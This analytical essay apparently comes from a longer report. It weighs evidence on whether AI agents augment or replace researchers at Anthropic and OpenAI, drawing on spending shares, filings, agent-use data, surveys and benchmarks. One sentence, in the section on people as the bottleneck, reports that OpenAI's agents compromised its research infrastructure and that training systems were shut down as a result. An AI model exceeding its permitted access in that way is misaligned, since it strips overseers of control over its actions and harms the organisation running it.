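Temporarily removing AI has that bias too, but also an opposite one. A team that has organised its work around agents may be able to do almost nothing on the first day without them, then recover as people relearn old habits, switch to other models or hire. Twelve working days without AI could therefore overstate or understate how much a permanent withdrawal would matter.

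## What does spending on computing and staff reveal?

Companies rarely go without their AI or their engineers, so there is little direct evidence of how much they need each. How a company divides its research budget is indirect evidence, and some companies publish what they spend on each. The *capital share* is the part of research spending that goes to compute and equipment rather than people. If AI takes over work that people used to do, a company should spend more on running AI and less on salaries, which would raise the capital share.

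The firm of ten programmers shows the limits of this reasoning. Suppose each programmer costs $200,000 a year and the AI costs $1 million. With all ten employed, AI accounts for a third of the $3 million total, whether the programmers have become more valuable (situation B) or redundant (C). If the firm then dismisses eight of them (D), AI's share of the budget rises to 71%. The capital share rises when a company starts paying for AI and again when it dismisses staff, but it is the same in B and C.

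### When automation raises the capital share

An AI company would need a lot of compute even if people did all of its research, because researchers use it to train and test models. Its capital share therefore depends on the price of chips as well as on automation. The effect of chip prices depends in turn on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If that elasticity is a constant, *s*, research output is

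R = (a × K^((s−1)/s) + (1 − a) × L^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1)),

where *K* is the amount of compute, *L* is the amount of labour and *a* is the weight of compute in production. Automation raises *a*, because machines take over tasks that people did.

A company that minimises its costs spends until the last dollar on compute adds as much research as the last dollar on staff. If a unit of compute costs *r* and a worker costs *w*, the ratio of their marginal products must then equal *r*/*w*:

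(a/(1 − a)) × (K/L)^(−1/s) = r/w.

Solving for the amount of compute per worker gives

K/L = (a/(1 − a))^s × (w/r)^s,

and multiplying both sides by *r*/*w* turns the amounts into spending:

rK/wL = (a/(1 − a))^s × (r/w)^(1−s).

A rise in *a* always raises compute spending relative to labour spending, but a fall in the price of compute can move the ratio either way. If *s* is above one, the company buys enough extra compute when the price falls that its compute bill grows relative to its payroll. If *s* is below one, extra compute is of little use without extra people, so the compute bill shrinks relative to payroll. If *s* is exactly one, the price doesn't affect the ratio. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used that assumption in its main model, which is convenient because any rise in the capital share would then come from a change in *a*.

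The table shows compute's share of spending after various changes at a company that used to spend equal amounts on compute and staff. Wages stay the same in every case.

| Change | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation doubles a/(1 − a) | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| The price of compute halves | 41% | 50% | 67% |
| Both | 50% | 67% | 89% |
| Each researcher gets twice as much done | 59% | 50% | 33% |

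If *s* is 0.5, cheaper chips can hide a lot of automation, because the two together leave the share at 50%. If *s* is 2, cheaper chips alone raise the share to 67%, which an outsider could easily mistake for the effect of automation.

The last row shows that a rising capital share doesn't by itself show that AI has replaced researchers. In that row, AI has made researchers more productive without replacing any of them, yet when *s* is 0.5 the share rises to 59%, the same as with automation. It rises because more productive researchers run more experiments, which need compute. If their pay also doubled, the share would stay at 50%.

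### Can compute replace researchers?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *s* for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Taking logarithms of the equation for compute per worker gives a straight line with slope *s*:

ln(K/L) = s × ln(w/r) + constant.

They therefore measured how much compute per employee rose as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. In their baseline specification, the slope was 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

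In an alternative version of their model, they assumed that researchers need to run experiments near the scale of the largest current models. They replaced the amount of compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. They then estimated *s* at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *s* is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

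The estimates conflict because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because models grew so fast. Labour's share of spending fell as companies devoted more of their budgets to compute. If the estimate uses the price of a unit of compute, this shift means companies were substituting compute for labour as it became cheaper. If it uses the price of an experiment, the same shift means companies couldn't easily do without experiments, since they spent a larger share on them even as the price rose.

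The choice of specification changes how to interpret a company's accounts. If the price of compute halves, an elasticity of 2.58 implies that compute spending triples relative to labour spending, while an elasticity of zero implies that it halves. If a company initially spent equal amounts on the two, compute's share of the total would rise to 75% in the first case and fall to 33% in the second, without any automation.

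There are reasons to doubt both. If the baseline were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, but it does, drastically. The baseline also falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, where cheaper chips lower the capital share rather than raise it. With a standard error of 0.10, though, it isn't clearly different from one.

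The estimates for frontier experiments vary less, from −0.77 to 0.13, but they depend on the weakest data. Few companies publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. The categories may not match exactly, but this estimate puts experiments at nine times training compute, compared with the third that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

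Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Even a reliable estimate for those years wouldn't show how easily AI agents can replace researchers. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the companies' research before 2025, so the compute in their data is what researchers used for experiments. Internal inference, the compute a company uses to run AI for its own staff and research, is a different input. A researcher can't run a thousand-chip experiment without the chips, but an agent might write the code for it in the researcher's place. Experimental compute could therefore be a strong complement to researchers while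 internal inference is a close substitute for them.

An input's share of spending might also be used to estimate *b*, which measures how strongly output depends on the number of staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that *b* for each input equals that input's share of spending if a company minimises its costs and doubling every input would double its research effort. Under these assumptions, a company that spends 26% of its research budget on staff would increase its research effort by about 0.26% if it had 1% more staff.

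But a company that keeps surplus staff isn't minimising its costs. In the firm of ten programmers, *b* is 1 in situation B and 0.05 in C, where each programmer adds one feature out of 200. Salaries, and therefore cost shares, are the same in both. Cunningham and colleagues argue that when a company doesn't optimise fully, its cost shares still reflect what it believes each input adds. That is reasonable if the company has misjudged its staff, but not if it knowingly keeps surplus staff to avoid severance pay or because a manager wants a large team.

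### Anthropic's spending and its stock pay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, contains the most detailed public accounts of a company that mainly builds AI models. The company's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. These costs include cloud computing fees, data centres, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Personnel costs rose 486% to $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, according to press reports of the filing, which implies about $540 million a year earlier.

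Computing's share of combined spending on computing and staff therefore fell from 81% to 74%. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic shifted its spending from computing toward staff in the same year that Claude came to write nearly all of its code.

Most of the increase in personnel costs was stock pay, the shares and share options that employees receive on top of their salaries. Stock pay rose from $286 million to $2.2 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. By 2026 it made up about 70% of personnel costs, so the direction of the trend depends on how stock pay is counted.

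| Treatment of stock pay | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Include all of it | 81% | 74% |
| Hold it at its 2025 level | 81% | 88% |
| Leave it out of both years | 90% | 90% |

Excluding only the $1.9 billion increase in stock pay makes compute's share appear to rise sharply. The share is flat if all stock pay is excluded, because compute costs and the remaining personnel costs both grew about 3.8-fold.

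Stock pay is a real cost because employees accept it in place of cash and existing shareholders give up part of the company to provide it. Omitting it would make researchers look much cheaper than they are. But the amount a company books in a given half-year also depends on its share price and on accounting rules, which have little to do with who does the research.

Compute's share will drop in the quarter when Anthropic's public offering closes, even if everyone's work stays the same, because Anthropic will then book a cost for its restricted stock units. These are promises of shares that employees receive if certain conditions are met. One condition depends on the offering, so Anthropic had not booked any cost for the units by the end of June 2026. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic would have booked $2.9 billion at once if the offering had closed on 30 June. Adding all of that to the first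 half would cut compute's share to 60%, although some of it pays for work in earlier periods. The offering was still pending on 17 November, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Anthropic's compute costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts staff costs at $107,000 per worker per month, presumably including stock. If the $1.7 billion is comparable with the earlier personnel figures, compute's share of combined spending on compute and staff rose from 74% in the first half to 85% in the third quarter.

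Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had run short of capacity and bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Compute's share rose because of that purchase, not because AI took over that much of the staff's work in one summer. Without it, the share would have been 74% again.

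Some of the $5 billion went to extra chips and some to a higher price per chip. Short-term capacity cost significantly more than multi-year contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Anthropic hasn't published the difference in price. If short-term capacity cost twice as much, the quarter's compute bill at multi-year prices would have been about $7.3 billion, and compute's share would have been 81%.

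The accounts therefore show no clear shift in spending from staff to compute. They are also the wrong accounts for judging whether AI has automated research and software work, because total compute includes the chips that serve customers, and total personnel costs include salespeople and lawyers.

### Training, customers and internal use

Anthropic needs more compute to run Claude as it gains paying customers, however it does its research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the compute bill by use, based partly on the filing and partly on estimates.

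| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Training, research and internal use grew from about half of total compute spending to about two-thirds. When only this compute is added to personnel costs, its share of the sum falls from 69% to 65% with stock pay included and rises from 83% to 86% without it. All four figures probably understate the capital share of research, because the compute figures are minimums and the personnel costs cover the whole company. If half of personnel costs went to researchers in both years, the share including stock pay would fall from 82% to 79%. For comparison,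 Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models.

Removing customers' compute therefore gives a better measure of research spending, but stock pay still determines the direction of the trend. And the $5.93 billion combines three very different uses:

- Final training runs produce the models that Anthropic sells. Their cost depends mainly on how large a model the company decides to train.
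- Experiments test ideas for future models. Researchers need this compute whether or not they use AI to design the experiments.
- Internal inference runs Claude for Anthropic's staff and research. Of the three, only this compute could be doing work that employees used to do.

If Anthropic's computing bill rises because it trains a larger model, the capital share rises even if AI has taken over no additional work. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs its compute as one resource shared by all workloads and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Anthropic also gives no breakdown by chip type and doesn't state its capacity in gigawatts. An outsider therefore can't separate the amount of compute from its price, and the formula for the capital share requires both.

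The boundaries between the uses aren't always clear either. In reinforcement learning, a company trains a model by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding the successful attempts, so running the model makes up much of the training. Companies also run models to produce training data and to test new versions. One company might count all of this as training and another might count part of it as internal inference, even if they use their chips in the same way.

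### Internal inference per researcher

Total spending on compute may not reveal a large change in how a company does research. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers might spend $5 billion on compute, including $50 million on internal inference. A year later, it might have 2,000 researchers and spend $10 billion, including $1 billion on internal inference. Total compute spending per researcher would still be $5 million, but internal inference spending per researcher would have risen tenfold, from $50,000 to $500,000. Measuring spending per researcher also excludes ordinary growth, because the figure stays the same when a laboratory doubles both its staff and its internal inference without automating anything.

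Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 announcement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues think spending on internal inference is probably still small compared with research spending on staff and experiments, but they found no public data on its size at any company.

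A small part of the compute bill could still pay for a great deal of work. According to the title of a Business Standard article, the value of Anthropic's internal Claude usage exceeds its monthly employee costs. If that value is what customers would pay, the cost to Anthropic is much lower, because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving paying customers. At that ratio, internal use worth $1.7 billion a quarter, equal to the cost of staff, would cost about $250 million to provide, which is less than 3% of the third-quarter compute bill.

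Staff use of Claude also costs Anthropic revenue, which doesn't appear in the accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic described itself as consistently short of compute, with more demand from customers than it could meet, so it could have sold some of the capacity its employees used. If it gave up that revenue deliberately, it must consider the internal use very valuable, which is evidence against situation A, where AI changes little. But this evidence doesn't distinguish B, where AI makes researchers more productive, from C, where it does their work for them.

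Cunningham and colleagues also want the figure to judge whether AI research could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, a one-point improvement has about the same effect as running 15 to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by internal inference's share of research spending gives the increase in total research effort. If the share is 10%, a one-point improvement raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3%.

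They estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires an increase of about 15% per point. Internal inference would then have to make up at least half of research spending, even with the more favourable figure of 30%. This threshold is very rough, because the range of 15 to 30% comes from 2023 research that they consider out of date. Still, it gives outsiders a reason to ask companies what share of their research spending goes to internal inference, and some idea of what would count as a large share.

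Growth and prices can still change internal inference per researcher. Growth matters because companies buy compute long before they use it. Anthropic links its recent rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. When a new data centre opens, a company may let its staff run many more agents because it has the chips. When customer demand surges, it may limit how much compute those staff can use. In both cases internal inference per researcher changes even though the AI's ability to do the researchers' work has not.

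Long compute contracts can also reverse the usual pattern in which firms hold on to staff during a slump. By the end of the third quarter, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute, according to Financial Express. It can't easily cancel many of these contracts, and it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments regardless of use. In a slump, it could cut its staff much faster than its compute. The capital share would rise, and the remaining researchers would have idle chips for their agents. In the accounts, this would look like AI replacing staff, even if the company had lost people it needed.

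Spending on AI can fall even as staff use it more, if the cost per task drops. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The company attributed the saving to lower prices and better efficiency, with its margins unchanged. If Anthropic's own costs fell by the same proportion and each researcher delegated 50% more tasks, its spending on internal inference would fall by 10% (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). Moving staff to a larger, more expensive model would raise spending even if the number of tasks stayed the same.

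Waste also inflates spending on internal inference. A researcher might set ten agents to work on the same bug and keep the best fix. That may be sensible if compute is cheap and the bug is important, but it uses as much inference as fixing ten such bugs with one agent each. Agents can also repeat a failed approach for hours, or produce analyses that nobody reads. Employees who know that their managers track AI use have a reason to use more of it, as Amazon found with its internal leaderboard.

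## Why do AI companies keep hiring while AI does more of their research?

Anthropic and OpenAI both hired quickly while their researchers were starting to run agents all day. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, to about 5,300, so more than four in five had worked there for less than two years. In March 2026, OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources.

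Three explanations are plausible. People may be the bottleneck, so each new researcher adds more than before (situation B). The business may be growing so fast that it needs more people however much work AI does. Or staffing may lag behind the technology, so the companies still employ people they no longer need (situation C).

### Who the companies are hiring

Neither company appears to have published how much of its growth is in research and how much is in sales, support and operations. OpenAI planned to put most of its recruits in product development, engineering, research and sales, and it was hiring to compete with Anthropic and Google, including for corporate customers. The report gave no number for any of these groups.

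Total headcount alone is a poor test of whether AI has replaced researchers. If a company with 4,500 employees hired 3,500 salespeople and support staff, its headcount would rise by 78% even if it hired no researchers.

There is direct evidence of research hiring in one area, safety and alignment at OpenAI. The company's documented work in that area, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% from January to September 2026. The November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's series on AI in its own research, attributes the rise both to new hires and to researchers who moved from other work. So the company was still recruiting some researchers while agents were in heavy use.

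### Revenue per employee

Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The increase is weak evidence about automation, because Anthropic earns money when customers use Claude. If a bank doubles the number of Claude agents it runs, Anthropic's revenue rises even if Anthropic's researchers work as before. A laboratory with nothing to sell would have no revenue per employee even if AI did all its research.

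Revenue per employee also depends on the period used. The blog thezvi reports that Anthropic's revenue was $35 billion over twelve months, including $16.8 billion in the last three. Dividing the twelve-month total by 5,300 employees gives $6.6 million each. Annualizing the last three months instead gives $12.7 million, but the difference comes from the choice of period, not from a change in how productive employees were.

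Revenue also includes money that the company passes on to its suppliers. Anthropic spent more than half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on computing, so its staff contributed much less than revenue per employee would imply. Moving customer support to a contractor would also raise revenue per employee, even though people would still answer every call.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

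OpenAI has published much better evidence about how its researchers work, starting with *Research acceleration* (2026) in September. The table shows the daily value of agent use for the median researcher and for one at the 90th percentile of use. The July figure comes from Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования* (2026), and the September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

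| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | $162 | not given |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

These are the prices that OpenAI charges customers, and running the agents presumably costs it less. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Even so, the median rose roughly fifteenfold in three months. At 250 working days a year, the October median comes to $600,000 per person.

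Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" for every human workday. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the November figure was 5.7 per researcher, up from 0.5, and more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

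### Why running time is not labour

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday adds up the running time of every agent, including agents started by other agents. The total is 24.8 hours per human workday, and OpenAI counts an hour whether or not the agent achieves anything in it. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents do the work of three extra researchers for each human one.

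If an agent watches a training run for twelve hours overnight, that counts as 1.5 agent-workdays, but without the agent a researcher might have checked the charts only three times. Monitoring is one of the uses that grew most at OpenAI, so this kind of work is probably a significant part of the agent-workday total.

Running time can also understate what agents do. If an agent spends 20 minutes writing code that would take a person four hours, it has done half a day's human work but logged only a twenty-fourth of an agent-workday. Without knowing the mix of cases where running time overstates and understates the work, an outsider can't convert it into human labour, or even tell whether the conversion should raise or lower the figure.

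### More experiments and fewer requests for help

In August 2026, OpenAI recorded its highest number of experiments per active experimenter since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. Use of Codex, its coding agent, had risen over the same period, but so had the supply of compute, and a researcher with twice the chips can run twice the experiments without an agent. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than experiment counts because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time.

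The clearest case of replacement in the September account is technical help. Researchers used to post questions in an internal channel when an experiment crashed, and specialists from other teams answered. Daily requests have fallen by more than half since January, according to Finance.ua, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they have moved. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours, and one team stopped holding them.

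That team stayed together and moved on to improving other parts of OpenAI's systems after AI took over one of its tasks. OpenAI reports no job losses from the change. Whether this supports the bottleneck explanation depends on how valuable the improvements are, because a company with more specialists than it needed would also give them other work. OpenAI doesn't say how valuable the improvements are.

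### What agents finish on their own

OpenAI had an AI system read records of its researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would take a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an unclear outcome. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed a human to intervene at least once.

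According to the November instalment, the rate at which agents succeeded without help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

Agents with a 46% success rate can save a researcher a lot of time without being able to replace her. Suppose she has 100 tasks that would each take her three hours, or 300 hours in all. She gives them all to agents, spends 20 minutes checking each result, and redoes the 54 that failed. The checking takes 33 hours and the redoing takes 162, for a total of 195, so she works about 1.5 times as fast. If she left, the agents would still produce 100 results, but 54 would be wrong and nobody would know which.

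In practice, checking is less reliable than that. TechRadar notes that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The success rates also cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers probably keep the tasks they expect the models to fail, which raises the rate, but they also delegate harder tasks as the models improve, which lowers it.

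### Who decides what to work on

OpenAI sorted its agents' work using the Epoch AI task list described earlier. The list's six categories cover a research project from start to finish: deciding what to work on, designing the approach, building code and datasets, running and monitoring systems, analysing results, and communicating them. Epoch's researchers split a task further whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times. Experts disagree about when AI will be able to do tasks that call for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, so the researchers split those tasks especially finely.

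In January, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of everything, including notably more technical help and monitoring. High-level planning was still a very small share of their output.

OpenAI measured that fraction in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which makes planning look rarer than it is. Advice on which of two projects to pursue might take a thousand tokens, while writing the code for the chosen project might take several million. Even if researchers asked agents to make every major decision, planning would still be a tiny share of the tokens.

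Interviews are better evidence on this point. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models helped carry them out. Researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, and one credited it with important ideas. Staff generally thought they were better than AI at picking promising directions, though one doubted that this would last "for any length of time".

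### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

This is close to a removal test by questionnaire, and the answers should be very different in situations B and C. In the firm of ten programmers, losing the AI cuts output from 200 features to 100. In B, losing five programmers cuts output by the same amount, so the firm should be willing to give up at most five, or 50%, to keep the AI. In C, it should be willing to give up all ten, because the AI alone would still ship 190 features. Even if the agents needed two programmers to direct them, the firm should be willing to give up the other eight.

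An answer of 40% is therefore near situation B and far from situation C. It also suggests that OpenAI had not reached what Cotra calls parity, where losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people. In B, an AI worth 40% of the staff multiplies output by 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7.

Respondents may be reluctant to call their colleagues dispensable, and METR's trials showed how badly developers can misjudge the value of AI, so the answers call for some caution. The question was also about frontier agents, so some people may have assumed they could fall back on older ones. On the other hand, a team can usually cope without some members more easily for three months than for three years, so the short period should have made respondents more willing to give up colleagues.

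The two answers also suggest that both staff and compute limit research, but that compute limits it more. If research output depends on each input raised to a constant power, and losing 30% of compute hurts as much as losing 40% of staff, then the power for compute is ln 0.6 / ln 0.7, or about 1.4, times the power for staff. An extra 1% of compute would be worth about as much as an extra 1.4% of staff.

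### Asking staff whether AI could replace a researcher

Anthropic has asked its employees more directly whether its models could replace an entry-level researcher, and reported the answers in system cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, none of 16 respondents thought the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months, even with better tools. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview two months later, one of 18 thought the model already was one, and four thought it had an even chance of becoming one with three months of work on its tools.

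These surveys are too small to show much. Even if none of the 16 people in a random sample answered yes, about one in six of all employees could still think the answer is yes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

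A drop-in replacement is also a high standard. AI might do 80% of a junior researcher's work, letting one person cover five jobs, and everyone could still truthfully answer that it can't replace a researcher.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

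### How AI does on tests of research

Test results look much stronger than the success rates inside OpenAI. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that public models complete half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The length of tasks they can manage is doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on slightly under half of tasks that take two to four hours.

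Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a larger gap between benchmark projections and AI's performance inside companies for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. It estimates that these tasks are about 9 minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The lengths projected from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate already adjusts for researchers who gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks.

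Part of the difference is in how people measure human time. METR's times are for skilled programmers who are new to the code, while an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that test tasks are also well defined and self-contained, whereas in a workplace it may not be clear what needs doing. The companies still pay people to work that out, among other things.

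AI is already very good at parts of research besides coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

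Judging whole projects seems to be harder. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans. A model that was guessing would do that well about one time in 25, and testing several models made it more likely that one would do so by luck. In Sarah Wang's rerun in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

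A model with better judgement than the experts would also disagree with them sometimes, but it would probably agree with them more often than chance. Together, the two tests suggest that AI can choose the next experiment better than a person once somebody has set the problem, but that people are still better at deciding which problems to work on. This matches how OpenAI's researchers divide the work.

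Cost may be another reason to keep people. METR's "expenditure horizon", introduced in July 2026, is the research budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. AI achieves more for the money below that budget, and the person does above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models had horizons from $0 to $3,300. The human figure is very uncertain and the models are now outdated, but a company could sensibly have used AI for small improvements and people for large ones in the same project.

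### Did the new staff speed up the research?

Anthropic's research has sped up while its staff has grown more than fivefold, so the extra people could be the cause. In that case AI might have changed little, as in situation A. METR spent 11 weeks examining this, with access to internal data and staff. Its best estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

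Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's reasoning that a hiring spree may have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that figure properly. Naam says some of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of it to higher spending and other inputs.

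Situation A still looks unlikely for Anthropic's research. The doubling is also compatible with staff feeling 12 times as productive. By the bottleneck formula, if 55% of the work became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the work as a whole would be about twice as fast.

### People as the bottleneck

METR's interviews support the bottleneck explanation. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI advances research mainly by assisting people rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who welcomed METR's report, summarised it as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The frequent interventions at OpenAI, the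 weak results on TASTE and the 40% answer also support this explanation, though only the 40% answer quantifies what people add.

AI has also created work for people. OpenAI shut down part of its training systems on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored them under tighter restrictions. Safety work grew significantly faster after that. This resembles the "expanding pie" model, in which more automation keeps creating new tasks for researchers.

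The bottleneck explanation accounts less well for how many people the companies hire. If the scarce input is judgement about which projects to pursue, a laboratory needs more people with excellent judgement, and there may be only a few hundred of them. It doesn't obviously need thousands of engineers. Extra researchers also need chips for their experiments, and the trade-off survey suggests chips are even scarcer than staff.

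### A growing business

Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, which is enough to explain hiring in sales, support, finance and law. Heavy use of AI has not removed the need for these employees. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median user in the company's customer support department used Codex 32 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median user in its legal department used it 13 times as much.

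A company with twice the customers needs more chips and support staff, but not twice as many researchers, because a model needs to be trained only once however many customers use it. Growth still gives the company more money for research and a stronger reason to stay ahead of competitors. But if AI could replace researchers, the company could spend that money on chips and AI agents instead of people.

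OpenAI's *The work now within reach* offers another version of the argument, in which cheaper work makes more projects worth doing. Anthropic may be an example. According to its *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the number of engineers had also grown fivefold, the company would have been merging 40 times as much code. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain, and OpenAI wrote its essay for customers, who it hopes will spend more. But a company that wanted only its 2024 output would have had little reason to hire so many engineers.

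Expansion can therefore explain most of the growth in total headcount, and a company growing this fast would hire whether or not AI had replaced its researchers.

### Staffing that lags behind

The timing gives this explanation some support. When OpenAI's hiring plan became public in March 2026, the company's agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. By October that rate had doubled, and the plan was still due to run until December. Recruiting takes months, so some people will have started jobs that managers designed when AI was much weaker.

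Anthropic is also under little financial pressure to identify surplus staff. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi. Cyert and March would expect slack to build up in these conditions.

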